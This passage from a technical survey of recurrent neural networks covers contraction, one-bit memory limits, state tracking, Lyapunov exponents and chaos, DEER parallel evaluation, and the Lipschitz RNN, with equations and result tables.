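| Plain recurrent network | 17.65 | 19.4 |
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9 |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5 |
| M²RNN layers with some attention layers | 13.00 | 55.6 |

The plain recurrent network is clearly the worst, but Mishra and colleagues attribute most of its deficit to its small state. In a smaller model, replacing the state vector of 1,360 numbers with matrices totalling 86,016 numbers lowered the perplexity from 33.45 to 26.41, and adding a forget gate lowered it further to 22.97. The best model in the comparison combines recurrent layers with attention, the mechanism that gives a transformer direct access to earlier tokens.

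The success of transformers also does not support the conjecture in the form that the truncation theorem suggests. A transformer has no recurrent state, but it keeps a record of every token in its context and can use any of them, not just a short window of recent inputs. Miller noted in 2018 that transformers are not strictly feed-forward in his sense. Practitioners have largely replaced the LSTM, but with a network that has better access to distant inputs.

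Newer recurrent networks still use a modified limit on the spectral norm. Mishra and colleagues note that linear networks with more expressive, input-dependent state updates need such a limit at every step to train stably. The networks that succeeded on the Python sessions allow eigenvalues from −1 to 1 inclusive. An eigenvalue of −1 reverses the sign of a stored number without shrinking it. Parity requires this operation, and a norm strictly below 1 prevents it.

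## Storing one bit: the memory that a contracting network gives up

To compute parity, a network must hold one bit and flip it whenever a one arrives. A contracting network fails even at holding the bit. In the smallest memory task, a pulse sets the bit to 0 or 1, the same inputs follow in either case for t steps, and the network must then report the bit. Miller and Hardt remark that, by their truncation theorem, stable models cannot have long-term memory. For one bit, a proof of a few lines limits the number of steps for which the network can hold it.

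### How long the bit survives

Let g be the distance between the two possible states just after the pulse. Both copies then receive the same inputs, so after t steps they are at most λᵗg apart. If the readout, the function that turns the state into an output, has Lipschitz constant M, the two outputs differ by at most Mλᵗg. Suppose a user needs an output gap of at least 1 to tell the two cases apart. Then the network can report the bit only while

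t ≤ log(Mg) / log(1/λ).

The right-hand side is finite for every λ below 1, so every contracting network fails after some number of steps. With g = 2, the bit survives for at most this many:

| λ | Steps with M = 1 | Steps with M = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 527 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 5,295 |

A longer memory therefore needs a more sensitive readout or a λ closer to 1, and either makes the output easier to disturb. For example, if the linear network hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ has a readout that multiplies the state by 100, the two outputs are 1.03 apart after 50 steps. A constant input disturbance of only 0.0005 moves each output by about half that distance. With λ = 0.999, a lasting disturbance can move the state by up to 1,000 times the disturbance's size. The limit stays finite in a weighted norm, which only introduces the constant K beside M in the formula.

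Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, analyse nearly the same task in linear continuous-time networks, which must reproduce the size of a pulse after a delay. They fix the length of the readout vector, because otherwise a network could solve the task with arbitrarily little activity by shrinking its input weights and enlarging its readout. Unless the delay is very short, the solution with the smallest weights stores the pulse's size along a single direction in which the state hardly decays, which corresponds to a λ just below 1. The solutions with the least activity, which were also the most sensitive to noise, pass the pulse's size along a chain of directions that amplifies it in time for the readout.

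Paaßen, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers*, prove a version that needs only a continuous readout. They compare a string of b's with a string that starts with a and continues with b's, which a simple finite automaton can tell apart. Under the constant input b, both runs approach the same resting state, so a continuous readout eventually gives nearly the same output for both. The result requires strings of unlimited length, and it does not cover a hard threshold, which is not continuous. In principle, a threshold can recover the bit from the sign of the state in hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁, which never changes. But after 50 steps a state that started at 1 has shrunk to 0.005, and any larger disturbance can flip its sign.

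Hammer and Tiño (2003) prove a converse to the truncation theorem in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*. They show that a contracting network can simulate any definite memory machine, an automaton whose output depends only on a fixed number of the most recent inputs. Fixing the contraction factor also makes it possible to say in advance how many examples are enough for learning, whatever the distribution of the data, which is not possible for recurrent networks in general.

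### A neuron that keeps the bit

The one-unit network hₜ = tanh(2hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) has no such time limit. Without input it has resting states near 0.96 and −0.96, and the sign of the state stores the bit. Near either one, the slope of the update is about 0.17, so each step removes more than four fifths of a small error. At 0, which is also a resting state, the slope is 2, so small errors roughly double at each step. The network is not contracting in any norm, because two copies with the same inputs can stay 1.92 apart forever.

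A single pulse of 2 moves the state from −0.96 to slightly above 0, and it then climbs to 0.96 without further input. Inputs smaller than 0.53 in size cannot flip a stored bit, however long they last. Inputs below 0.5 in size keep a state that starts between 0.8 and 1 within that range, where the network contracts with a factor of at most 0.72. The disturbance bound from the predictability argument therefore holds around each stored value. The bound can even be tighter than in a globally contracting network. For example, a lasting disturbance of 0.01 moves the state by 0.001 here, but by 0.1 in the linear network with λ = 0.9.

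Near the boundary between the two regions, a tiny difference in the starting state can determine which bit the network stores. Copies that start at 0.001 and −0.001 end up with opposite bits. Any continuous network that stores a bit has such a boundary, so no global bound of the earlier kind can apply to it.

### Why gradient descent struggles to learn it

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, used a neuron of this kind to argue that noise-resistant storage is hard to learn. Where the update expands small differences, uncertainty about the state grows exponentially, and a little noise can move it to the wrong resting state. Robust storage therefore requires the state to stay in a contracting region. There, as in any contracting network, the derivative of the final state with respect to an earlier one is a product of factors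 below 1, so it tends to 0 as the delay grows. For the neuron above, this derivative is roughly 10⁻⁸ after ten steps.

In a globally contracting network, the gradient vanishes because the early input no longer has any effect. In a network that stores a bit, the early input still determines the output, and a large enough change to it would reverse the answer. The gradient still vanishes because it measures only the effect of tiny changes, which die out. It therefore carries almost no information about how to set the bit correctly, and recent inputs dominate the weight updates.

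Bengio and colleagues trained a single neuron to hold a bit, set by its first three inputs, through the noise that followed. Training could adjust those three inputs directly, which is easier than learning to compute them, but it still rarely succeeded on long sequences. On the parity task, only two of their six methods found solutions: simulated annealing, which is a slow random search, and a method that passes discrete error signals backwards. El Hihi and Bengio, in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, attribute the difficulty to the number of factors in the product and reduce that number by adding units that change on slower time scales. This lowered the error on a similar storage task.

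The argument is about efficiency and does not show that training must fail. Bengio and colleagues report that starting with short sequences helps a lot, and recent experiments with tanh networks support this.

### From one bit to tracking a state

The one-bit proof extends to every task in which two input histories require different answers even when the same arbitrarily long sequence of inputs follows both. Examples include parity and tracking the order of three objects, since two different arrangements remain different when the same swaps are applied to both. A contracting network can, however, report whether the last ten inputs included a one.

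In *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) trained networks on parity, counting modulo 6 and permutations of three objects. The training sequences started short and grew to 60 steps. The table gives the longest test sequences, up to 1,000 steps, on which one-layer networks were still at least 90% accurate. A dash means training failed.

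| Network | What the update does to the old state | Parity | Modulo 6 | Permutations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh network | Multiplies by a matrix, then applies tanh | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Token-gated network | Multiplies by a matrix and by gates set by the input | 1,000 | 300 | 500 |
| Negative Mamba | Multiplies each coordinate by a factor between −1 and 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Simple AUSSM | Rotates pairs of coordinates | 300 | 100 | 60 |
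| Mamba | Multiplies each coordinate by a factor between 0 and 1 | – | – | – |

All the networks except the tanh network have an affine update, meaning that for a given input, the new state is a matrix times the old one, plus a vector. Chung and colleagues prove that an affine network cannot both preserve its stored states and correct errors along the directions that separate them. If a series of inputs leaves every answer unchanged, as two ones do in parity, the network must return each stored state to itself. An affine map that does this also preserves the differences between stored states, and therefore any error in the same directions. New errors add up until the states can no longer be distinguished.

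A tanh network can shrink errors around each stored state while keeping those states apart. When Chung and colleagues added noise to the state at step 20, the resulting error in the tanh network fell by several orders of magnitude within tens of steps. The error also shrank in Mamba, but through a general decay that also affects the stored information. The figures in the table come from the best of many training runs, so they do not show how reliably training finds such solutions. Some affine networks also lasted the full 1,000 steps on parity, where an error can change sign repeatedly without growing.

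Paaßen and colleagues instead store the information outside a contracting network. A trained classifier determines when to save the current state in a memory table and when to replace it with a saved one. This system can imitate any finite automaton, provided the network can distinguish sufficiently long input sequences. Contraction still limits the effect of disturbances between recalls, but a classifier error can replace the whole state.

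### Norm-preserving networks

The smallest change to the contraction condition is to allow λ = 1. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. If W is orthogonal, two copies of the linear network hₜ = Whₜ₋₁ + Uxₜ that receive the same inputs stay the same distance apart. *HadamRNN* (2025) demonstrates this with a 128-unit network in which disturbing one input moved the final state equally far regardless of the time step at which the disturbance occurred. When the update included ReLU, earlier disturbances had less effect.

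In the linear network, the initial gap of 2 stays at 2, and the bit remains readable as long as nothing disturbs the state. Disturbances neither grow nor fade, so the limit on their total effect is Lₓδt instead of Lₓδ/(1 − λ), and it increases with the length of the sequence. With Lₓ = 1 and δ = 0.01, a persistent disturbance can move the state by 1 within 100 steps, halfway from one stored value to the other. The tanh neuron can keep its bit indefinitely under a disturbance fifty times as large. For the linear network, the predictability argument therefore holds only for sequences of limited length, and only if the starting state is known, because its influence never fades.

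A norm of 1 does not by itself make the outputs sensitive. Networks with different weights can give identical outputs for every input sequence, and *Input-Output Equivalence of Unitary and Contractive RNNs* (2019) uses this to match contracting networks with norm-preserving ones.

Preserving information also does not guarantee that a network will learn to use it. In the copy task, a network reads ten symbols, waits and then reproduces them. *On Orthogonal Recurrent Neural Networks Quantization* (2024) uses this task with delays of up to 2,000 steps. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), an orthogonal network came close to perfect performance at a delay of 100 steps but could not maintain it, and at 250 steps it did no better than the baseline.

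### Contraction only near the states reached

Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020), in *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, seek contraction only at the final state. Their networks process a still image over many steps, so the input is constant and the state should settle. They take the matrix of derivatives of the update at the final state, add up each column, and penalise sums above 0.9 during training. The tanh neuron would pass this test at both of its stored values. The neuron is also a counterexample to their suggestion that squashing functions such as tanh are enough to make a network contract everywhere.

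The penalty encourages local contraction but doesn't guarantee it, because positive and negative entries can cancel in the column sums. A matrix with rows (5, −5) and (−5, 5) has column sums of 0 but stretches some vectors tenfold.

The main test was Pathfinder, in which a network must mark the dashed curve that starts at a white dot in a cluttered image. Networks trained for six steps scored 0.98 out of 1 both with and without the penalty. When they ran for 40 steps, the unpenalised network stopped marking the curve correctly, and the average distance between its final state and its state at step 6 was 43.6. With the penalty, this distance was 2.0. The penalised networks also did better on curves longer than those in training, so here stability improved the outputs under new conditions without reducing accuracy.

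Linsley and colleagues also used the penalty on MS-COCO, where the network must label every pixel in a photograph. The penalised network scored 41.6, against 39.4 for the feed-forward model it was based on. But a recurrent network without the penalty scored 41.5, so nearly all of the gain came from recurrence.

If the derivatives at the final state are small enough, the predictability argument holds near that state. Small errors in the state die out, extra steps do not change the answer, and a slight change to the image moves the resting state only slightly. A larger change may lead to a different resting state. The penalty also applies only to training images. Linsley and colleagues leave inputs that vary over time, as in tracking and control, to future work.

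### Shrinking areas instead of distances

A property weaker than ordinary contraction, k-contraction, shrinks areas when k = 2 and volumes when k = 3. Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2025), in *Lurie Networks with Robust Convergent Dynamics*, build it into continuous-time networks of the form

ẋ = Ax + BΦ(Cx + b) + c,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x, Φ applies a slope-restricted activation to each coordinate, and b and c are constant vectors. In a 2-contracting network of this kind, every bounded trajectory ends at a resting state, but there may be several of them, connected along a line. With k = 3 and some further assumptions, trajectories may instead approach an attractor in a plane, such as a cycle.

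To state the condition, let a be the average of the k largest eigenvalues of (A + Aᵀ)/2, L the steepest slope of the activation, and σᵢ the i-th largest singular value of a matrix. The network is k-contracting if a is negative and

L²(σ₁(B)²σ₁(C)² + … + σₖ(B)²σₖ(C)²) < ka².

Because a is an average, directions that contract quickly can compensate for one that expands. This leaves room for a bit, as a two-unit example shows:

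ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2 tanh(x₁), ẋ₂ = −2x₂.

The first unit is a continuous-time version of the neuron above, with stored values near ±1.92, and the second decays. The condition fails for k = 1, where it requires 4 < 1, but holds for k = 2, where it requires 4 < 4.5. Near zero, small gaps grow at rate 1 in the first direction but shrink at rate 2 in the second, so areas still shrink.

Richardson and colleagues defined the weights by formulas that guarantee the condition, so ordinary training cannot violate it. They trained networks to predict how three simulated systems evolve from their starting states. The table gives the mean squared error for starting states outside the training range, first without and then with added noise.

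| Network | One resting state | Two stable resting states | Attractor in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie, k-contracting | 0.003 / 0.02 | 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 1.28 |
| Lurie, unconstrained | 0.06 / 0.27 | 0.18 / 0.44 | 5.96 / 6.79 |
| Ordinary contracting network | 0.01 / 0.03 | 2.38 / 7.97 | 20.9 / 30.3 |

The ordinary contracting network does well on the system with one resting state and badly on the other two, whose long-run behaviour it cannot reproduce. Its design also fixes some weights that a Lurie network can train, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference. Comparing the two Lurie networks is fairer, and there the constraint lowered the error in every case.

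For k = 2, a bounded trajectory will still settle, which rules out cycles and chaotic signals. But the theorem does not identify which resting state it will reach, and near a boundary a small disturbance can send it to a different one. The guarantee also covers only networks whose input enters through the starting state, so it does not apply to a network in which later pulses reset the bit. Richardson and colleagues note that k-contraction does not ensure stability in systems that vary with time, and they leave the conditions for changing inputs to future work.

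## Chaos and predictability in networks trained without a stability constraint

Ordinary training does not give a network a contraction factor, but one can still run the trained network and measure whether small errors in its state grow or shrink. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures their average growth rate over a whole trajectory, whereas Miller and Hardt searched for the worst single update they could find.

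### Computing the exponent

Let Jₜ be the Jacobian of the update at step t, the matrix of partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. In a tanh network this is W with each row multiplied by that unit's current slope. One step turns a tiny error u in the state into J₁u, and a second step turns that into J₂J₁u. The largest Lyapunov exponent Λ is the long-run growth rate of this product:

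Λ = lim (1/T) log ‖J_T … J₂J₁‖ as T → ∞.

After t steps a tiny error has grown or shrunk by a factor of roughly e^(Λt). If a computer multiplies the Jacobians directly, at Λ = 1 the product exceeds the largest double-precision number after about 710 steps. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, instead start with a random vector of length 1. At each step they multiply it by the next Jacobian, record the logarithm of its new length and scale it back to length 1. The average of the logarithms estimates Λ. Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, follow a set of perpendicular vectors in this way, which gives one exponent for each dimension of the state. For their LSTMs this took about 4% of the training time.

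A positive exponent limits how far ahead anyone can forecast the state. An error of size ε reaches size Δ after about

(1/Λ) log(Δ/ε)

steps. At Λ = 0.1, an error of one millionth reaches one hundredth after 92 steps. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately extends the forecast by only 23 steps, and so does every further tenfold improvement.

In a contracting network no Jacobian has a norm above λ, so the Lyapunov exponent Λ is at most log λ, or −0.105 for λ = 0.9. A negative exponent does not imply that a network is contracting, however. Without input, the tanh neuron that stores a bit has an exponent of about −1.8 on every trajectory that starts away from 0, yet two copies with opposite bits never converge. The exponent describes only how tiny errors around one trajectory grow or shrink, and these errors shrink in both copies.

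The exponent is an average over time, so some steps may expand errors even when it is negative. Gonzalez and colleagues allow for this with a constant a, so that k steps multiply an error by at most a·e^(Λk). With a = 100 and Λ = −0.1, an error can exceed its original size for up to 46 steps. The same weights can also have a negative exponent on one input sequence and a positive one on another.

### With and without input

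Laurent and von Brecht trained an LSTM on the Penn Treebank that behaved this way, with trajectories that converged on real text and diverged when all inputs were zero. They studied the zero-input case more closely in an LSTM with two units and random integer weights. They perturbed one starting state 100,000 times, by at most 10⁻⁷ in each coordinate, and ran each copy for 200 steps. The final states were spread over essentially the whole attractor, the set of states the network visits in the long run. A two-unit GRU also had a chaotic attractor. Neither two-unit network was trained, so of the gated networks they examined, only the Penn Treebank LSTM is evidence about training.

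Laurent and von Brecht then designed a network that cannot be chaotic without input. Its update is

hₜ = θₜ ∘ tanh(hₜ₋₁) + ηₜ ∘ tanh(Wxₜ),

where the gates θₜ and ηₜ take values between 0 and 1 and depend on the previous state and the current input. With zero input the second term vanishes. The state is then bounded, so each coordinate of θₜ stays below some fixed number smaller than 1. Since tanh never lengthens a number, every coordinate shrinks by at least that factor at each step, and the state tends to zero from any start.

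This network was almost as accurate as an LSTM of the same size. The table gives perplexities. Dropout regularises a network by switching off random units during training.

| Text and number of parameters | LSTM | Chaos-free network |
|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank, 5 million | 105.1 | 106.3 |
| Penn Treebank, 20 million, with dropout | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Penn Treebank, 50 million, with dropout | 71.8 | 72.2 |
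| Text8, 46.4 million | 139.9 | 142.0 |

Chaos therefore does not explain the LSTM's success at predicting words. But the proof covers only zero input, and the network may not contract when it receives data. For example, if one unit has θ close to 0, η = σ(10h − 5), and an input that holds tanh(Wx) close to 1, its update is roughly h ← σ(10h − 5), which has stable fixed points near 0.007 and 0.993. Two copies of the unit with the same input can then stay apart for as long as that input lasts. Mamba's recurrence cannot have a positive Lyapunov exponent for any input sequence, because it multiplies each coordinate of the old state by a factor between 0 and 1.

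### Are trained networks usually chaotic?

Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020) argue in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?* that recurrent neural networks are not chaotic. They trained a plain recurrent network and an LSTM on *Anna Karenina* and followed about 15,000 trajectories in each setting. Without input, every trajectory settled at a single resting state. When each network received its own most probable word as the next input, every trajectory ended in a repeating cycle. After 40 passes through the training text, the average cycle was 101 words long for the plain network and 4,018 for the LSTM.

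The researchers could reproduce chaos with weights from earlier work, so the disagreement is about how common chaos is, and two networks trained on one novel are not enough evidence to resolve it. Their test checks for eventual repetition and does not measure the Lyapunov exponent. A text of a few hundred words ends long before a cycle of 4,018 words repeats, and small errors may still grow within that text.

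Measurements suggest that training often brings Lyapunov exponents close to zero. Vogt and colleagues trained 60 character-level LSTMs on *War and Peace* with different learning rates and dropout rates, then computed the exponents while test text drove the networks. Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero predicted better. However, the calculation covered only the output vector h, not the cell c, so it describes only part of the LSTM's state. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) describes an LSTM whose exponent, measured after the input stopped, was negative early in training and gradually rose. Its validation loss was lowest at about the time the exponent crossed zero and the network became chaotic. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) reports a similar result for networks of damped oscillators. Unconstrained training gave them average damping values between 0.07 and 0.23, some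 below and some above the measured stability limit of 0.121.

Learning can also lower a chaotic network's largest Lyapunov exponent toward zero. *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) gives a theory of how slow learning turns initially chaotic activity into stable activity suited to a task.

Memory is a likely reason for these results. Inputs and gradients fade more slowly as a negative Λ approaches zero, and *Lyapunov spectrum of random neural networks* (2026) notes that pushing the exponents towards zero during training helps networks learn long-range dependencies. If so, training for long memory pushes networks towards the region where guarantees against disturbances are weakest.

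A network with a positive exponent can still produce reliable output. *Discrete signaling mediates chaotic regularization in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes chaotic networks that compute reliably when the output is read at a well-chosen time. This is consistent with the forecast formula, because a small error takes time to grow large enough to change an answer. Errors passing through a transformer's layers also have few steps in which to grow. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) found that training made every layer of the Pythia language models more expansive, but this is growth over a fixed number of layers, not a long-run rate over time.

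### Evaluating all steps at once

Stability also affects how fast a computer can run a recurrent network. Each state depends on the one before, so the obvious method takes T sequential steps for a sequence of length T, however many processors are available. This was a major disadvantage of recurrent networks compared with transformers. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (Gonzalez, 2026) recounts that mathematicians knew by 1975 that parallel processors speed up linear recursions but do not, in general, speed up many nonlinear ones. In 2023 two groups found a way to repeatedly apply the linear technique to nonlinear networks.

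The method, called DEER, starts by guessing the whole sequence of states h₁, …, h_T. Each guess has a residual, the amount by which it violates the update rule:

rₜ = hₜ − φ(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

Evaluating the network now means minimising half the sum of the squared residuals, which is zero only for the true sequence. DEER replaces the update by its linear approximation around the current guess and solves for a new guess h⁺:

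h⁺ₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁, xₜ) + Jₜ(h⁺ₜ₋₁ − hₜ₋₁).

Everything on the right except h⁺ₜ₋₁ is already known, so each step multiplies h⁺ₜ₋₁ by a known matrix and adds a known vector. Two such steps combine into a single step of the same form. Processors can combine neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then pairs of pairs, covering 1,000 steps in about ten rounds. One iteration therefore takes time proportional to log T.

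The starting state is known, so the first iteration makes h₁ exact, the second makes h₂ exact, and so on. DEER thus needs at most T iterations, but it saves time only if it needs far fewer.

### Why stability makes this fast

In a contracting network, small residuals guarantee small errors. If eₜ is the distance between the guessed and true states, then

eₜ ≤ λeₜ₋₁ + ‖rₜ‖.

This is the same inequality as for a disturbed input, with the residual as the disturbance. The error over the whole sequence is at most 1/(1 − λ) times the residual over the whole sequence, however long the sequence is.

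A guessed sequence of states for a chaotic network can be wrong by one millionth at the first step and follow the update rule exactly afterwards. Its total residual is one millionth, but at Λ = 0.1 the guess is off by one hundredth after 92 steps and continues to drift. Very different sequences therefore have almost the same residual, so the function being minimised is nearly flat around the solution.

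Gonzalez and colleagues quantify the flatness by a number μ. Its square root is the smallest factor by which the matrix of derivatives of the residuals can stretch a change in the guessed sequence. The inverse of that matrix consists of products of successive Jacobians, the same products that define Λ. If the norm of every product of k Jacobians lies between b·e^(Λk) and a·e^(Λk), then for Λ ≠ 0

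(1/a)(1 − e^Λ)/(1 − e^(ΛT)) ≤ √μ ≤ e^(−Λ(T−1))/b.

With a and b set to 1, √μ is at least 0.095 for every T when Λ = −0.1, but below 10⁻⁴³ when Λ = 0.1 and T = 1,000. The assumption is stronger than requiring a negative exponent on the true trajectory, because it must also hold along the guesses that the method passes through.

Each DEER iteration takes time of order log T, so the total time is of order (log T)² if the number of iterations also grows only as log T. The number of iterations grows this slowly if every iteration reduces the error by a fixed factor and the initial residual grows no faster than a power of T. About log T iterations then bring the guess close to the solution, where DEER roughly squares the small error at each iteration and needs only a few more.

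The first assumption does not always hold. Gonzalez and colleagues prove that DEER's error eventually falls by a fixed factor per iteration, but their bound contains a constant that may grow exponentially with T. If it does, the bound guarantees convergence only within about T iterations. They can remove this constant when λ is below 1/3. For other contracting networks, they obtain (log T)² by starting with gradient descent and switching to DEER near the solution. The number of gradient steps is proportional to 1/μ, and 1/μ can reach 10,000 at λ = 0.99, so the worst-case guarantee is useful only for very long sequences.

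### What the experiments found

DEER did much better than this worst case. Gonzalez and colleagues tested it on random, untrained networks of 100 units and varied the size of the weights to change Λ. At T = 1,000, the number of iterations rose sharply where Λ crossed zero. On one H100 graphics processor, DEER was about ten times faster than step-by-step evaluation for stable networks and ten to a hundred times slower for chaotic ones. In one chaotic network, DEER's solution had a residual of zero to double precision but diverged from the step-by-step result after about 300 steps.

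DEER converged in few iterations even on a system that does not contract everywhere, a simulated particle moving randomly in a landscape with two wells. Small errors shrink inside the wells and grow between them, but the particle spends most of its time in the wells, and Λ was −0.0145. In each of 20 runs, DEER needed at most about 35 iterations for 10,000 steps. The initial guess mattered. The usual choice of all zeros lies in the unstable region between the wells, so the runs used random states instead.

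The last experiment compared nine chaotic systems with their observers, which estimate a system's full state by combining its equations with a stream of partial measurements. The table shows four of the systems, each over 30,000 steps of 0.01 time units. Exponents are per time unit.

| System | Exponent of system | Iterations for system | Exponent of observer | Iterations for observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
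| Lorenz | 1.02 | 30,000 | −6.28 | 3 |
| Rössler | 0.01 | 29,288 | −0.07 | 7 |
| Thomas | 0.01 | 12,747 | −3.07 | 7 |
| Chua's circuit | 0.02 | 697 | −1.37 | 14 |

The sign of the exponent separates the slow cases from the fast ones, but its size does not predict the number of iterations. For example, Chua's circuit has a larger exponent than the Rössler system but needed far fewer iterations.

These results give developers a reason besides safety to constrain networks. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute DEER's fast convergence in *ParaRNN*'s 7-billion-parameter language model to the limits its designers put on the weights. But "predictable" in their title means only that small errors in the state fade.

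### Chaotic targets

A model of a chaotic system should itself be chaotic. For example, the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of atmospheric convection, have a positive Lyapunov exponent, and a faithful model of them must have one too. A contracting network with a constant input settles at a single resting state, so it cannot reproduce chaotic motion when it runs without measurements to correct it. If the network receives its own output as its next input, the combined loop must have the positive exponent, so it cannot contract even if the network inside it does.

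Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, prove that chaotic recurrent networks are hard to train. The derivative of a late state with respect to an early one is a product of Jacobians, so over T steps it grows roughly as e^(ΛT), where Λ is the largest Lyapunov exponent. At Λ = 0.1, the derivative across 1,000 steps is about 10⁴³. Gradients stay bounded as the sequence gets longer if the network settles into a stable fixed point or cycle, but they diverge for almost every starting state that leads to a chaotic attractor. The theorem covers plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, so gates do not avoid the problem. Forcing every Lyapunov exponent to zero or below would keep the gradients from exploding exponentially, but the network would then fit chaotic data very poorly.

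Their remedy changes the training instead of the network. Every τ steps, they replace the network's state with one calculated from the data, which stops the error from growing and cuts the chain of derivatives. They suggest τ = (log 2)/Λ, the time a small error takes to double, with Λ estimated from the data beforehand. At Λ = 0.1 this is 7 steps.

They judged the trained networks by whether the freely running model reproduced the shape of the attractor and the mix of frequencies in the data, because pointwise forecasts of a chaotic system soon fail even for a good model. An LSTM trained on the Lorenz system did well with τ = 30 and badly with τ = 5 or τ = 200. For temperature records from Jena, Germany, with trends, yearly cycles and noise removed, the estimated exponent was about 0.017, which gives a τ of 41 steps. The best intervals were again close to the formula's value. The usual remedy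 of clipping the gradient to limit its length gave much worse results on both datasets, even with LSTMs.

The restriction applies to free-running models, not to every network that deals with a chaotic system. The Lorenz observer in the table contracts strongly, with an exponent of −6.28, because incoming measurements keep correcting its state. Without those measurements, no contracting network could continue the Lorenz trajectory for long.

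## The Lipschitz RNN and other continuous-time networks built to converge

Designers of stable networks often start from a differential equation, because the conditions for convergence are less restrictive there than for a step-by-step update. A continuous-time recurrent network specifies how fast the hidden state changes,

ḣ = f(h, x),

and a computer turns this back into steps. The simplest way is the Euler method, which follows the current direction of change for a short time Δt:

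hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + Δt·f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

The result is an ordinary recurrent network, but it may not inherit the stability of the equation.

### How large a step keeps the network stable

A differential equation contracts with rate c if the gap between any two solutions with the same input shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). The equation ḣ = −10h contracts with rate 10, and its Euler version multiplies the state by 1 − 10Δt at each step. With Δt = 0.05, each step halves the state, but with Δt = 0.3, each step overshoots zero, doubling the state's size and flipping its sign.

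Rotation lowers the limit further. Suppose a two-dimensional state circles the origin at speed ω while drifting inwards at rate c. An Euler step follows the tangent of the circle, which leads outwards, and multiplies the distance from the origin by

√((1 − cΔt)² + (ωΔt)²).

This is below 1 only if Δt < 2c/(c² + ω²). With c = 0.001 and ω = 1, the limit is about 0.002. At a step size of 0.03, the state grows by 39% over 784 steps, even though every solution of the equation shrinks.

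Bullo, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2021), in *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces*, give the general rule. If f has contraction rate c and Lipschitz constant ℓ in the same weighted Euclidean norm, the Euler version contracts for every step below 2c/ℓ². To prove it, they expand the squared gap after one step. Contraction of the equation lowers it by at least 2cΔt times the old squared gap, while the squared length of the step adds at most ℓ²Δt² times the old squared gap. The contraction factor therefore satisfies

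λ² ≤ 1 − 2cΔt + ℓ²Δt².

The rotating example reaches this limit exactly. The best factor the proof guarantees is √(1 − c²/ℓ²), at a step of c/ℓ², which gives λ = 0.995 when ℓ is ten times c. *Wasserstein Stability of Contracting Flows* (2026) calls equations with a large ℓ/c stiff and also finds that they need smaller steps. For equations that change over time, *A Contraction Theory Approach to Optimization Algorithms from Acceleration Flows* (2021) gives the same limit, with c as the lowest contraction rate at any time.

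### The Lipschitz RNN

Erichson, Azencot and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks*, add a linear part to the usual tanh term:

ḣ = Ah + tanh(Wh + Ux + b), y = Dh,

where y is the output, b a constant vector and D the output matrix. The name refers to the nonlinearity, since tanh has Lipschitz constant 1. That is true of most recurrent networks, and it does not limit how strongly the whole network reacts to its input. Erichson and colleagues compute no gain bound for any trained model.

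They build A from a freely trainable matrix V and two tuning parameters, β between 0.5 and 1 and g above 0:

A = (1 − β)(V + Vᵀ) + β(V − Vᵀ) − gI.

W has the same form, with its own trainable matrix. The symmetric matrix V + Vᵀ stretches or shrinks the state along perpendicular axes, while the skew-symmetric matrix V − Vᵀ only rotates it. At β = 0.5, the formula gives V − gI, an unrestricted matrix with a shift. At β = 1, only the rotation and the shift remain, so the linear part shrinks the distance between any two states at rate g. Values of β between 0.5 and 1 limit growth and decay without removing them, which is meant to keep gradients from exploding or vanishing.

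The stability theorem concerns an equilibrium h*, a state at which ḣ is zero at all times. It covers any activation function with steepest slope L. Every state converges to h* exponentially fast if W is invertible, the symmetric part of A, (A + Aᵀ)/2, has only negative eigenvalues, and one of two further conditions holds:

- (a) Every eigenvalue of the symmetric part of A is larger in absolute value than L‖W‖.
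- (b) The activation function never decreases, W + Wᵀ has only negative eigenvalues, and AᵀW + WᵀA has only positive eigenvalues.

Under condition (a), the linear part pulls two states together at some rate a, and the nonlinearity can push them apart at a rate of at most L‖W‖. The equation therefore contracts in the ordinary norm with rate a − L‖W‖ for any input, even one that changes over time. A lasting input disturbance δ can then move the output by at most

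‖D‖L‖U‖δ/(a − L‖W‖),

which is the kind of figure that a safety argument needs.

For tanh, the theorem covers only constant inputs under condition (b), because tanh never takes the same value twice and so a state can be an equilibrium at all times only if Ux stays constant. Networks that meet condition (b) need not contract when the input changes. For example, A = −I and a matrix W with rows (−0.1, 4) and (−4, −0.1) satisfy it. Suppose the input saturates one unit, where the slope of tanh is almost 0, and holds the other near zero, where the slope is 1. If the input swaps these roles after every unit of time, a small gap between two states grows by a factor of about 1.7 every two units of time.

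### Did the trained networks meet the conditions?

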